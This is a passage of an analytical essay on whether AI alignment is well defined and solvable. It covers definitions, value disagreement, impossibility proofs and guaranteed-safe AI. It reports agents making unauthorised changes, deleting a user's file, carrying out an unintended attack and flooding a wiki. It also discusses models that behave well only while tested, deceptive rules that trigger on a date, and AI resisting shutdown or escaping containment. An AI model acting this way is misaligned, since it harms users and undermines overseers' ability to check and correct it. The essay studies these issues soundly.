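In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) extends the frame problem to values, arguing that any fixed statement of values will fail to fit situations that an AI system itself brings about. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system may later become able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. The developers' idea of transparency did not distinguish such explanations from accurate ones, because at the time it did not need to.

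Reiter's axioms also need revising when somebody discovers something like the pot of red paint. Spizzirri, who objects only to specifications that nobody revises, would want the developers to revise theirs too. But the pot of paint shows what the new axiom should contain, whereas observing the system does not show which kind of transparency people ought to value. Records of people's choices don't settle this either, because the same choice may express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding.

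### Success with the wrong objective

A machine that fails to prove that a sound plan will work, or that blows up its own battery, looks incompetent, and anyone who wants a more capable machine has a reason to fix these failures.

Soares argued that wrong objectives differ from false beliefs. False beliefs tend to lower a system's score, so the system has an incentive to correct them, and they limit what it can do until they are corrected. A wrong objective creates no such incentive, because the system measures its success by that objective. Nor does it limit the system, which can pursue the wrong objective very effectively. If this is right, work on making AI more capable may solve the relevance problem, as it largely has in practice, without solving alignment.

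The recent tests give this argument some support. In the office test, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Avoiding side effects is therefore at least partly a separate ability from completing tasks.

But some side effects may come from incompetence. The coding agent that emptied the file may have given no weight to the user's wish to keep it, or it may never have considered that the user would want it. In the second case, the agent failed to notice what was relevant, much like Dennett's robot. Chen and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish the two explanations because they check only the final state of the files. The hacking incident that METR investigated is clearer, since the agents had recognised that nobody intended the attack.

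### A possible deadline

Reiter published his solution 22 years after McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem, and the delay did little harm. Soares thinks alignment researchers may not have that long. He compares advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can repair from Earth only if its antenna, its receiver and the code for installing updates all work. Likewise, people might be able to correct a system more intelligent than themselves only if they built certain parts of it properly from the start.

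Logicians made progress on the frame problem by proposing a method, finding a counterexample such as the Yale shooting problem, and trying again. In alignment, this trial and error would be dangerous if the counterexample were a powerful system that people could no longer correct. That danger sets a deadline for solving alignment only if serious failures do not appear first in weaker systems, where people can study and fix them. So far, developers have corrected many faults in language models after releasing them, but nobody knows whether this will still work once people can no longer check the systems' plans.

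### What one case can prove

Other disputed problems ended differently from the logical frame problem. In 1887 the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. They expected this motion to shift a pattern of light and dark bands by 0.4 of the distance between bands, but found a shift of less than a twentieth of that. Physicists went on developing ether theories until Einstein made the ether unnecessary in 1905. A physicist in 1890 could have defended this research by pointing to its precise questions, skilled researchers and useful results, as a defender of alignment research might today.

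Biologists had a similar dispute about whether living things contain a vital force that physics and chemistry cannot explain. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch came to believe that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not turn into a whole one. Biologists have since discovered much about how the cells of an embryo influence one another and no longer look for a vital force. But Driesch was right to ask how half an embryo could produce a whole animal. Similarly, even if someone showed that "human values" is a confused target for AI, it could still matter when an agent deletes the wrong files.

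A single case can refute a general rule. The logical frame problem shows that a problem need not be confused just because specialists argue for decades about what it is, and the ether shows that capable people can make progress on a problem that has no solution. But we can't use either case to estimate how likely alignment is to have a solution. To do that from history, we would need a large sample of disputed problems that weren't chosen for how they ended. If real problems and pseudo-problems were equally likely to cause long disputes, a long dispute would be no evidence either way.

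The comparison is most useful where people can check a method against agreed answers, as logicians did with the Yale shooting problem. Researchers can do something similar for an office assistant whose user has authorised a short list of changes, but not yet for a system that must decide for itself which changes people would want.

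## Is alignment defined clearly enough to be a problem?

The first of the three claims in Großmann's November 2026 paper is that alignment is not well defined. If this claim is right, researchers cannot solve the alignment problem, because nobody has settled what they are trying to achieve.

### Judging by results

People often call an AI system misaligned because something went wrong. Großmann objects that the word can then explain any failure, so nobody can test whether it applies. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It would have done well by everything its users knew and wanted at the time. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, anyone who judged by results would have to conclude that the system had been misaligned all along. They might have to reverse this verdict if transformers then prevented a worse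 disaster, because there is no set date after which results stop counting.

Asking what people intended helps only a little, because an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have approved of. Someone who chooses among these after a failure can describe almost any harm as unintended. Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. Alignment likewise needs a target set in advance. A system could then cause accidental harm even though it met its target, or miss the target without harming anyone.

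This is a good objection to careless use of the word, but it has a practical remedy. According to Großmann, OpenAI and METR now classify unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does damage. METR could apply this classification to the Hugging Face incident without inferring misalignment from the harm, because the agents had recognised that the attack was unintended.

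OpenAI had a pressing reason to settle on a definition. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which requires deciding what to report.

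### Whose values?

Großmann also argues that "human values" do not determine a single, stable target, even if we try to fix one in advance. This objection combines a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic one (how to know what people want and what an action will lead to) and a dynamic one (how the target changes over time).

To illustrate the epistemic problem, Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to another molecule. A new pathogen then appears that relies on a very similar binding, so the same help could now serve a harmful purpose. Whether people would have wanted the system to help depends on something nobody knew. This makes alignment difficult but not undefined. The car in the example of measuring speed had exactly one speed at each moment, even when nobody could calculate it. The alignment target can also allow for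 ignorance, as the law of negligence does, by requiring the system to act reasonably on the information it has.

The dynamic problem comes closer to being a problem of definition. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed greatly within a few decades. People could update the target in response, much as they amend laws. But an AI system may itself cause the change, which Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, a system that selects people's news might win their approval by making them easier to please. If we judge such systems by the preferences people had before using them, we would also have to condemn a music service that taught someone to love opera, but if we use their later preferences, we reward manipulation. A definition of alignment has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, which brings us back to the normative problem.

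Normative choices arise even in small technical tasks. In 2016, researchers developed a way to remove stereotypes from the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The method is mathematical, but someone had to decide which association was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

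Most people would accept that decision. It is harder to agree on what a chatbot should do when a fifteen-year-old tells it in confidence that she has been drinking, and her parents ask it what she said. Some people think parents have a right to know, and others think telling them would be a betrayal. Refusing to answer would side with the girl, because it would keep what she said from her parents.

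"Human values" therefore fail Hadamard's uniqueness condition, but this is not always a defect. Someone who needs any two numbers that add up to 10 can choose 3 and 7, and an architect can design a good house even if many others would have pleased the client. The difficulty arises when people disagree about the condition a solution has to meet.

Suppose one person wants two numbers that add up to 10 and another wants two numbers that multiply to 10. The pair 3 and 7 satisfies only the first person, but 5 + √15 and 5 − √15 satisfy both. If the second person wanted a product of 30 instead, no pair of real numbers would satisfy both, because two numbers that add up to 10 have a product of at most 25.

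Similarly, people with different values may still agree that some behaviour is acceptable and some is not. Hardly anyone wants an assistant to delete irreplaceable files. But there may be nothing the chatbot could do about the girl's drinking that everybody would accept. Disagreement about values therefore leaves the target undefined in cases like hers, but not in every case.

### Agreeing on a procedure

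Some philosophers propose to supply the missing constraint by agreeing on how to choose the alignment target. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles.

Gabriel and Keeling develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that both intentions and the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless" are incomplete targets for a system that deals with many parties, because neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

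Two children can divide a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece, even if one cares about the icing and the other about the cherries. They have to accept the procedure, but they can disagree about what makes a piece good. Google DeepMind (2020) lists three candidate procedures for AI. People could look for principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. They could combine individual views, for example by voting. Or they could choose principles without knowing their own position in society, behind a "veil of ignorance".

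*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tests the last of these in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil more often chose principles that told an AI to prioritize the worst-off, and more often endorsed them on reflection. They did so because they thought more about fairness, not because of their political orientation or attitudes to risk.

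The studies show that people can use such a procedure, and that the choice of procedure affects the outcome. People who knew their own position chose differently, so an ordinary vote might have produced other principles. Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That can still be an improvement, since people who disagree bitterly about taxes often accept the result of the same election. But if one group favours a vote and another favours the veil, the problem again has no unique solution, because the groups disagree about which procedure to use.

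A list of agreed principles would still leave some decisions open. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026), when people compare a model's answers, the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of cases. For example, honesty and kindness may call for different answers when a beginner asks whether a first novel is any good. A person or the model then has to decide how the principles apply.

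Human institutions have the same difficulty. Laws do not settle every case, yet "obey the law" is a meaningful instruction, partly because courts settle the disputed cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests a similar approach for AI, with less focus on involving people in training and more on holding AI accountable to those its decisions affect. Its model is public health officials, who make controversial decisions under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons for them.

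### Is "solving" the right word?

A different complaint is that alignment is the wrong kind of thing to solve. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* argues that people imagine a research team publishing the solution and everyone then living in harmony with AI. A category mistake treats something as a kind of thing it is not. In the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The post compares alignment to marriage, which nobody expects a research paper to solve because it needs constant attention as the partners and their circumstances change.

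In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and also found the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Some papers gave none. The review mostly selected papers that at least tried to define the term, so the wider literature is unlikely to be clearer, though the search only covered papers up to November 2023. McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI agents. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot reach a "fully aligned end state" because nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model.

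These are good reasons to distrust anyone who promises to solve alignment permanently, but weaker reasons to stop talking about solutions. Scurvy has a solution, even though sailors still have to eat food with vitamin C. A general rule can also cover cases that nobody has listed. Reiter's axiom about colour applies to any action, including those its writer never considered, as long as only painting changes colours. To rule out a solution to alignment, someone would have to show that no general method can work, and a long list of cases is not enough to show that.

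The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives a definition that does not require a permanent solution. It concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at almost any cognitive task. Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from its computer system. We fail on alignment if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. We solve it if all of the following are true:

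- we have avoided that outcome;
- we have built superintelligent AI agents;
- we can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities;
- we therefore have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, which means not building superintelligent agents, and from handling it, which means building them but restricting them to safe use on limited tasks such as mathematics. His definition of a solution does not require the agents to share all the values that people would hold after ideal reflection. A solution also does not have to last forever or work for even more capable systems. He hopes that safe superintelligent agents would help with those two problems.

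This definition largely passes the solution test, because it describes a result that people could aim for without first agreeing on all their values. But they might not be able to tell whether they had achieved it, since an agent that behaves well today might not behave well tomorrow.

The definition also relies on what people intended, which Großmann considers ambiguous. Carlsmith accepts that some cases are unclear. Suppose a developer's written rules imply that an AI should lie about its own safety when it believes a terrorist is questioning it, and the writers never thought of this situation. There may be no good answer to what they intended. But if the rules happened to imply that the AI should kill everyone, this would clearly be unintended. Carlsmith thinks that preventing the clear cases would often be enough, although he admits that some unclear ones may have very high stakes.

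Carlsmith's definition leaves out some things that other people want alignment to include. An AI that a cult builds to destroy the world has not gone rogue if it tries to do so. People who voluntarily hand power to AI systems have not lost control in his sense either, even if this turns out badly.

### A definition that excludes too much

An earlier attempt to narrow the definition of alignment shows how much a narrow definition can leave out. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) imagined a fleet of driverless cars that learn from rewards for avoiding accidents, driving close to the speed limit and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off along the motorway at exactly the speed limit. They now score very well on all three measures, none of which requires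 carrying passengers.

The paper defines a verifier *V*, which gives 1 to an acceptable course of events *s* and 0 to a catastrophic one. A reward is aligned if every way of behaving that earns close to the maximum reward meets this condition:

P(*V*(*s*) = 1) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *δ* is the probability of catastrophe we are willing to accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the usual definition of alignment amounted to setting *δ* to zero, and objected that every technology would then count as unsafe. Even perfectly designed driverless cars might put professional drivers out of work and lead to social unrest. Combustion engines, which involve no AI, contributed to climate change.

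They therefore separated "strategic" misalignment, in which a system changes the world as part of learning to increase its reward, from "agnostic" misalignment, in which the harm follows later as a side effect. A film recommendation program may learn what viewers like and only afterwards lead them to watch for hours. This misalignment is agnostic, so under the new definition it is not an alignment problem. The paper then proves that learning from data, the method behind most machine learning in use at the time, never produces strategic misalignment. For example, when a program learns to label photographs, its answers do not affect which photograph comes next.

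The proof depends heavily on how the paper sets up the verifier, which sees the photographs and their correct labels but not the program's answers. If the photographs and correct labels are acceptable, every program passes, including one that labels pedestrians as empty road. A language model that learned only from text would pass no matter what it wrote. The theorem shows only that such programs do not manipulate their training data, and most people mean much more than that by alignment.

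Today's language models also go through reinforcement learning, so the theorem no longer covers all of their training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning in the real world is not safe. They imagined developers who train a chatbot on text, release it, and then reward it for making people happy. The chatbot might learn that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and lower their intelligence so gradually that nobody notices.

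It is more hopeful about learning in a simulator, provided that a person who watches a simulated run can tell whether it is acceptable. If more than a fraction *δ* of runs are bad, the probability that *m* random runs all look fine is at most:

(1 − *δ*)^*m* ≤ e^(−*δm*)

To have at most a 1% chance of missing a failure rate above one in 1,000, we need about 4,600 runs, since e^(−4.6) is about 0.01. For a failure rate of one in a million, we need about 4.6 million. But with the chatbot, no number of runs would be enough, because even the bad ones look fine to the person watching.

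The new definition gives alignment a boundary, as intended, but it also excludes much of what worried people, similar to how the limit on the car's acceleration smoothed out the crash.

### Several problems under one name

According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a definition of alignment has to specify what we are aligning and what we are aligning it with. The table summarises three common answers identified in the paper. The last column is an inference from the paper's definitions.

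| Ideal | What to align | What to align it with | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that people can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | The system does what people ask it to do |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | An outside standard of what is good for society | The system does not cause or worsen harmful social trends |
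| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | No AI system takes control from people |

Some people also use "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of making an AI's reasoning intelligible, protecting people's ability to run their own lives, or teaching an AI everything that people value.

The ideals can conflict. Someone who wants reliable systems, or who worries about misinformation, will welcome a model that makes fewer false statements. Someone who worries about an AI takeover may object unless other safeguards accompany the improvement, because a more competent model could be better at deceiving the people who oversee it. Each could say they were working on alignment and regard the other's project as harmful.

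The name "frame problem" also covered several problems. Separating them let logicians work on how to describe actions without waiting for a theory of relevance. Separating the meanings of "alignment" can help in the same way. Two researchers who disagree about whether a new training method is progress on alignment may find that one means reliability and the other means preventing an AI takeover.

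But separating the versions of the problem helps less with alignment than with the frame problem, whose versions did not conflict. Reiter's axioms did not make robots worse at noticing what mattered. An AI developer may need one system that is reliable, good for society and unlikely to seize power, and must still decide what to do when these goals conflict.

The two names also changed in opposite directions. Philosophers broadened "frame problem", whereas researchers concerned about very powerful future systems began using "AI alignment" around 2016. Others later applied it to tasks such as getting chatbots to follow instructions. A company that makes its chatbot more helpful can therefore truthfully report progress on alignment while giving the impression of progress on preventing an AI takeover.

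The presupposition test gives different results for these meanings. We can drop the assumption that humanity shares one fixed set of values and ask how to make an AI system keep to a target that particular people have chosen in advance. Takeover avoidance survives this change almost as well as Carnot's question about engines survived the discovery that heat is not a fluid, since people with very different values would reject a takeover. Social judiciousness survives much less well, because a system could keep perfectly to a target chosen by a dictator.

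At least some versions of alignment also pass the solution test if the target is fixed in advance. Großmann accepts that developers can specify a narrow target, for example by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. The paper's second claim is that even then, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it encounters.

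## Do impossibility proofs show that alignment has no solution?

Großmann claims that neither training nor checks on a finished system can generally guarantee alignment. Training relies on a limited set of examples, and monitoring a running system will miss some harm. The most ambitious support for this claim comes from mathematical proofs. If these proofs apply to what people mean by alignment, they rule out a solution as conclusively as Lindemann's proof ruled out squaring the circle.

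### From halting to harm

Most of the proofs build on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose someone had such a procedure, H. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that P stops, and stops if H predicts that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such procedure can exist.

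A similar argument works for alignment. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program at all, whether running it would harm the user. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I, without affecting anything outside the computer's memory.
2. If T stops, it deletes all the user's files.

The new program is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

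Such a checker would have to settle hard mathematical questions. For example, a program might search for positive whole numbers with *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*, where *n* is greater than 2, and delete the user's files if it finds any. The program is harmless because no such numbers exist, but certifying it before 1994 would have required proving Fermat's last theorem.

Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property meets two conditions:

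- it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs;
- some programs have it and others do not.

"Has fewer than 100 lines" fails the first condition, and anyone can check it by counting lines. "Never advises a user to drink bleach" meets both, and so does any definition of "aligned" that concerns only a system's outputs.

### Containment and certificates

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the file-deleting kind of reduction in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) to argue that people could not control a superintelligent machine. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that its programming language has at least one operation that harms people in a finite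 time. It follows that no procedure can decide correctly in every case whether to stop the machine.

The proof applies only to strategies that stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. It does not rule out a cautious strategy that stops every harmful action and some harmless ones. Also, a machine that can simulate any program need not act on the results. For example, an interpreter with no command for deleting files can run any calculation and will never delete a file.

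Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that an alignment checker can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For example, a checker that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but not sound.

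| What the checker faces | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neural networks | P ≠ NP | No sound and complete checker is tractable |
| Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation | Alignment depends only on outputs, and some systems have it while others lack it | No sound and complete checker exists, however long it runs |
| Any system, with a finite number of tests | For any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers | No sound and tractable checker is complete |

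A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers once, from input to output. In the kind Agarwal considers, each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). A network with 100 units has up to 2^100, or about 10^30, on-off patterns, and a checker may have to work through many of them. Earlier researchers proved that this kind of checking is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast for every network could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems, such as finding the best timetable, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no method is fast for every network.

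Agarwal notes that today's language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have a fixed context window and store numbers with finite precision. Therefore, only the result about speed applies to them. A checker could in principle try every input such a model can take, but it would never finish in practice.

Agarwal illustrates the result about testing with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on numbers between those two values, so a tester who tries no number in that range cannot tell them apart.

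But the proof assumes that the checker can only run tests. Anyone who can read the system's parameters can see that 0.04 is less than 0.05. Developers can also read the parameters of their own networks, although they do not yet know how to tell from them whether a system is aligned. The example also depends heavily on requiring certainty. A tester who tries 230 numbers at random has about a 99% chance of hitting the gap at least once and exposing the difference. Agarwal accepts that such statistical assurance is possible, and classifies today's safety evaluations as attempts at it.

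### Is this more than the problem of induction?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan published a proof in 2024 that is meant to show that no amount of testing can establish how a language model will behave. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which Arvan wrote, compares two rules that a model might have learned:

- tell humans the truth;
- tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve my goals.

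Everything anyone could observe before that date fits both rules. By changing the date or the trigger, we can write infinitely many misaligned rules that fit any set of test results. Arvan concludes that developers cannot know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves.

Arvan's argument has the same structure as Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every test a bridge has passed also fits the rule "holds up lorries until next Tuesday". Arvan is right that tests do not logically guarantee future behaviour, but this is true of everything people learn from experience.

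The infinite number of rival rules does not make the argument stronger. We could give the honest rule a probability of 1/2 and its rivals 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to the other 1/2. We don't have to choose these numbers, but they show that a rule can have infinitely many rivals and still be probable. The argument also undermines Arvan's own proposal to control AI as we control people, through police, military and social practices, because our evidence that these work also comes from the past.

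A better reason to worry about AI in particular is that a model, unlike an emerald, may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A model with goals that its developers would reject has a motive to do this. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if agents can recognise evaluations, a finite number of behavioural tests cannot single out the aligned ones, though the tests still narrow down what the system could be. Unlike Arvan's general doubt, this is a specific problem that researchers can work on, for instance by making tests harder to recognise or studying what happens inside the model.

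### Proofs about particular programs

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a programmer usually wants to know about one program and can write it in a way that makes a proof easier.

Sorting, which Agarwal also mentions, is a simple example. One method takes the items of a list one at a time and inserts each in its proper place among those already sorted. A single item is always in order. If the first *k* items are in order, inserting the next one in its proper place gives *k* + 1 items in order. The method therefore sorts a list of any length. This short argument covers infinitely many lists, with no need to test any of them.

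Alfonseca and colleagues point to a harder case, the "busy beaver" programs, which write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016, nobody could yet prove that about 40 small programs, with five internal states, would run for ever. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The six-state record-holder that Alfonseca and colleagues cite runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, so particular cases can also be extremely hard.

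Developers can prove properties of useful software too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic compiler for the programming language C that its developers proved correct. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

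A computer can check proofs that nobody could read in full. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proofs, which show that 239 small test programs that call the libraries will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and operating system. An input of nearly that size has more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs. The proofs cover all of these inputs, which testing could never do.

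### Why "aligned" is harder to prove

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers what it would take to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. A memory error can be defined exactly in terms of what the processor does, but whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. An easily measured substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises for it.

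Großmann gives an example of a fairly clear rule that is still hard to apply. A model must write a secure chat application but must not help anyone attack software. It finds an unknown flaw in a widely used library and uses an unusual workaround to avoid the faulty function. The model has attacked nothing, but the workaround may show an attacker where to look.

Neural networks add another difficulty because they lack the readable structure of ordinary code. One fast way to check them is to calculate the range of values that each unit could produce. Suppose *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, one unit computes 2*x*, another computes *x*, and the output is the first minus the second. The first unit's range is 1 to 2 and the second's is 0.5 to 1, so the method shows only that the output is at least 0. In fact the output always equals *x*, which is at least 0.5. The method is sound, since it never proves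 anything false, but it fails to prove some things that are true.

Agarwal used this method to try to prove that a network with 32 hidden units had an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method succeeded for up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for 64% and above. That is a poor result for a tiny network, although the property may not have been true of the whole square, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

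### Guarantees relative to a model

Alfonseca and colleagues knew about software verification but thought it could not help with superintelligence. They objected that such a machine would use a Turing-complete language, but this objection is weak because ordinary software does too. Their better objection was that the machine's input would be the state of the world, which nobody can restrict in advance.

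Dalrymple and colleagues propose to deal with the world by describing it. Their "guaranteed safe" AI has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

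The specification doesn't have to contain everything people value. One proposed example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The world model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in that range.

The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. A system that is provably safe over *n* steps in the model is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

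(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With *ε* at one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

Großmann objects that an accurate enough world model is a strong assumption in an open, changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans. If such systems are possible, they argue, accurate enough world models should be possible too.

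That last reply is less convincing. A burglar needs to know when the owners are out and how the lock works. Guaranteeing that nothing in the house will come to harm requires knowing much more. Likewise, an AI system could understand enough of the world to carry out a dangerous plan even if no one has a model good enough to prove the system safe.

### What would a solution be?

Fodor argued that because anything a person knows might be relevant, a thinker would have to examine all of it, which would take too long. Some arguments against alignment similarly conclude that because any input might occur, a checker would have to try them all. But an index lets a search engine avoid reading every page, and the proof about sorting makes it unnecessary to test every list. Both use structure to avoid an exhaustive search. The comparison is limited because Rice's theorem has been proven, whereas Fodor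 only argued for his conclusion, and because nobody has yet found the structure that would make a proof about a large language model manageable.

Hadamard's first condition for a well-posed problem is that a solution exists. The alignment problem fails this condition if it means finding a procedure that correctly classifies every possible program, and no future technology will change that. But few people need such a procedure. They need to build at least one useful system and have good reason to trust it, and none of these theorems rules that out.

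Mathematicians have long known of problems like this. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Yet *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 has a solution, about 1.1673, which anyone can calculate to as many decimal places as they like. Abel's proof ended the search for the formula, but people continued to solve fifth-degree equations by other methods. Nayebi (2025) similarly uses barriers to alignment to find practical strategies that avoid them.

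*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises lower limits on the difficulty of alignment that hold even under the best conditions, not just in the worst case. But a lower limit only sets the minimum that alignment requires, and people may be able to meet that requirement.

Without a general guarantee, a solution might therefore be a way of designing systems so that people can check them, together with a statement of what the check assumes. Engineers already work this way. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas today fewer than 0.4% fail in ten years. Engineers achieved this by building the kinds of bridge whose strength they know how to calculate, without having a method for deciding whether any conceivable steel structure will stand.

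Großmann accepts that many uses of AI do not require perfection, but points out that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. That may be tolerable if each failure is a rude email, but not if one of them could be catastrophic. A restriction that makes a system easier to check may also make it less useful, as with the interpreter that cannot delete files. It is still an open question whether a system can be capable enough to do what people want from advanced AI and simple enough to check.

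## Does the problem disappear once models understand what people want?

Someone who hires a gardener to "clear the flower beds" expects the gardener to understand that this does not include the roses, and does not ask for proof that the roses will survive. People who worried about AI used to think that machines would lack this understanding, but language models now have a great deal of it. So perhaps nobody needs to solve alignment any more, just as nobody needs to list what matters in a flooded kitchen now that networks learn it from text.

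### The literal genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the old worry with a genie. Your mother is trapped in a building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The genie throws her out. You could add that she must survive, and then that she must not be horribly burned, but there would always be another condition to add, just as there was always another obstacle to McCarthy and Hayes's telephone call. Yudkowsky concluded that people value too many things for a simple formula to capture.

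In a 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that intelligence and goals are separable. She thought an intelligent machine's goals would probably have to develop as ours do, through a social and cultural upbringing. If so, a machine that learned to understand people might pick up their values in the process.

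The language model GPT-4 came out a few months later. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that it made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI had expected. The argument separates three achievements:

- understanding, where a system can work out what people value but might lie about it or stay silent;
- specifying, where people have something they can consult that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does;
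- caring, where a system actually tries to bring about the good outcomes.

GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally typed. Barnett took this as evidence that the problem of specifying what people want was well on its way to being solved.

MIRI's researchers replied, in Barnett's summary, that they had never doubted a clever machine would understand people, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Barnett accepted the first point but found several places where they had also called it hard to specify what people want. For example, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

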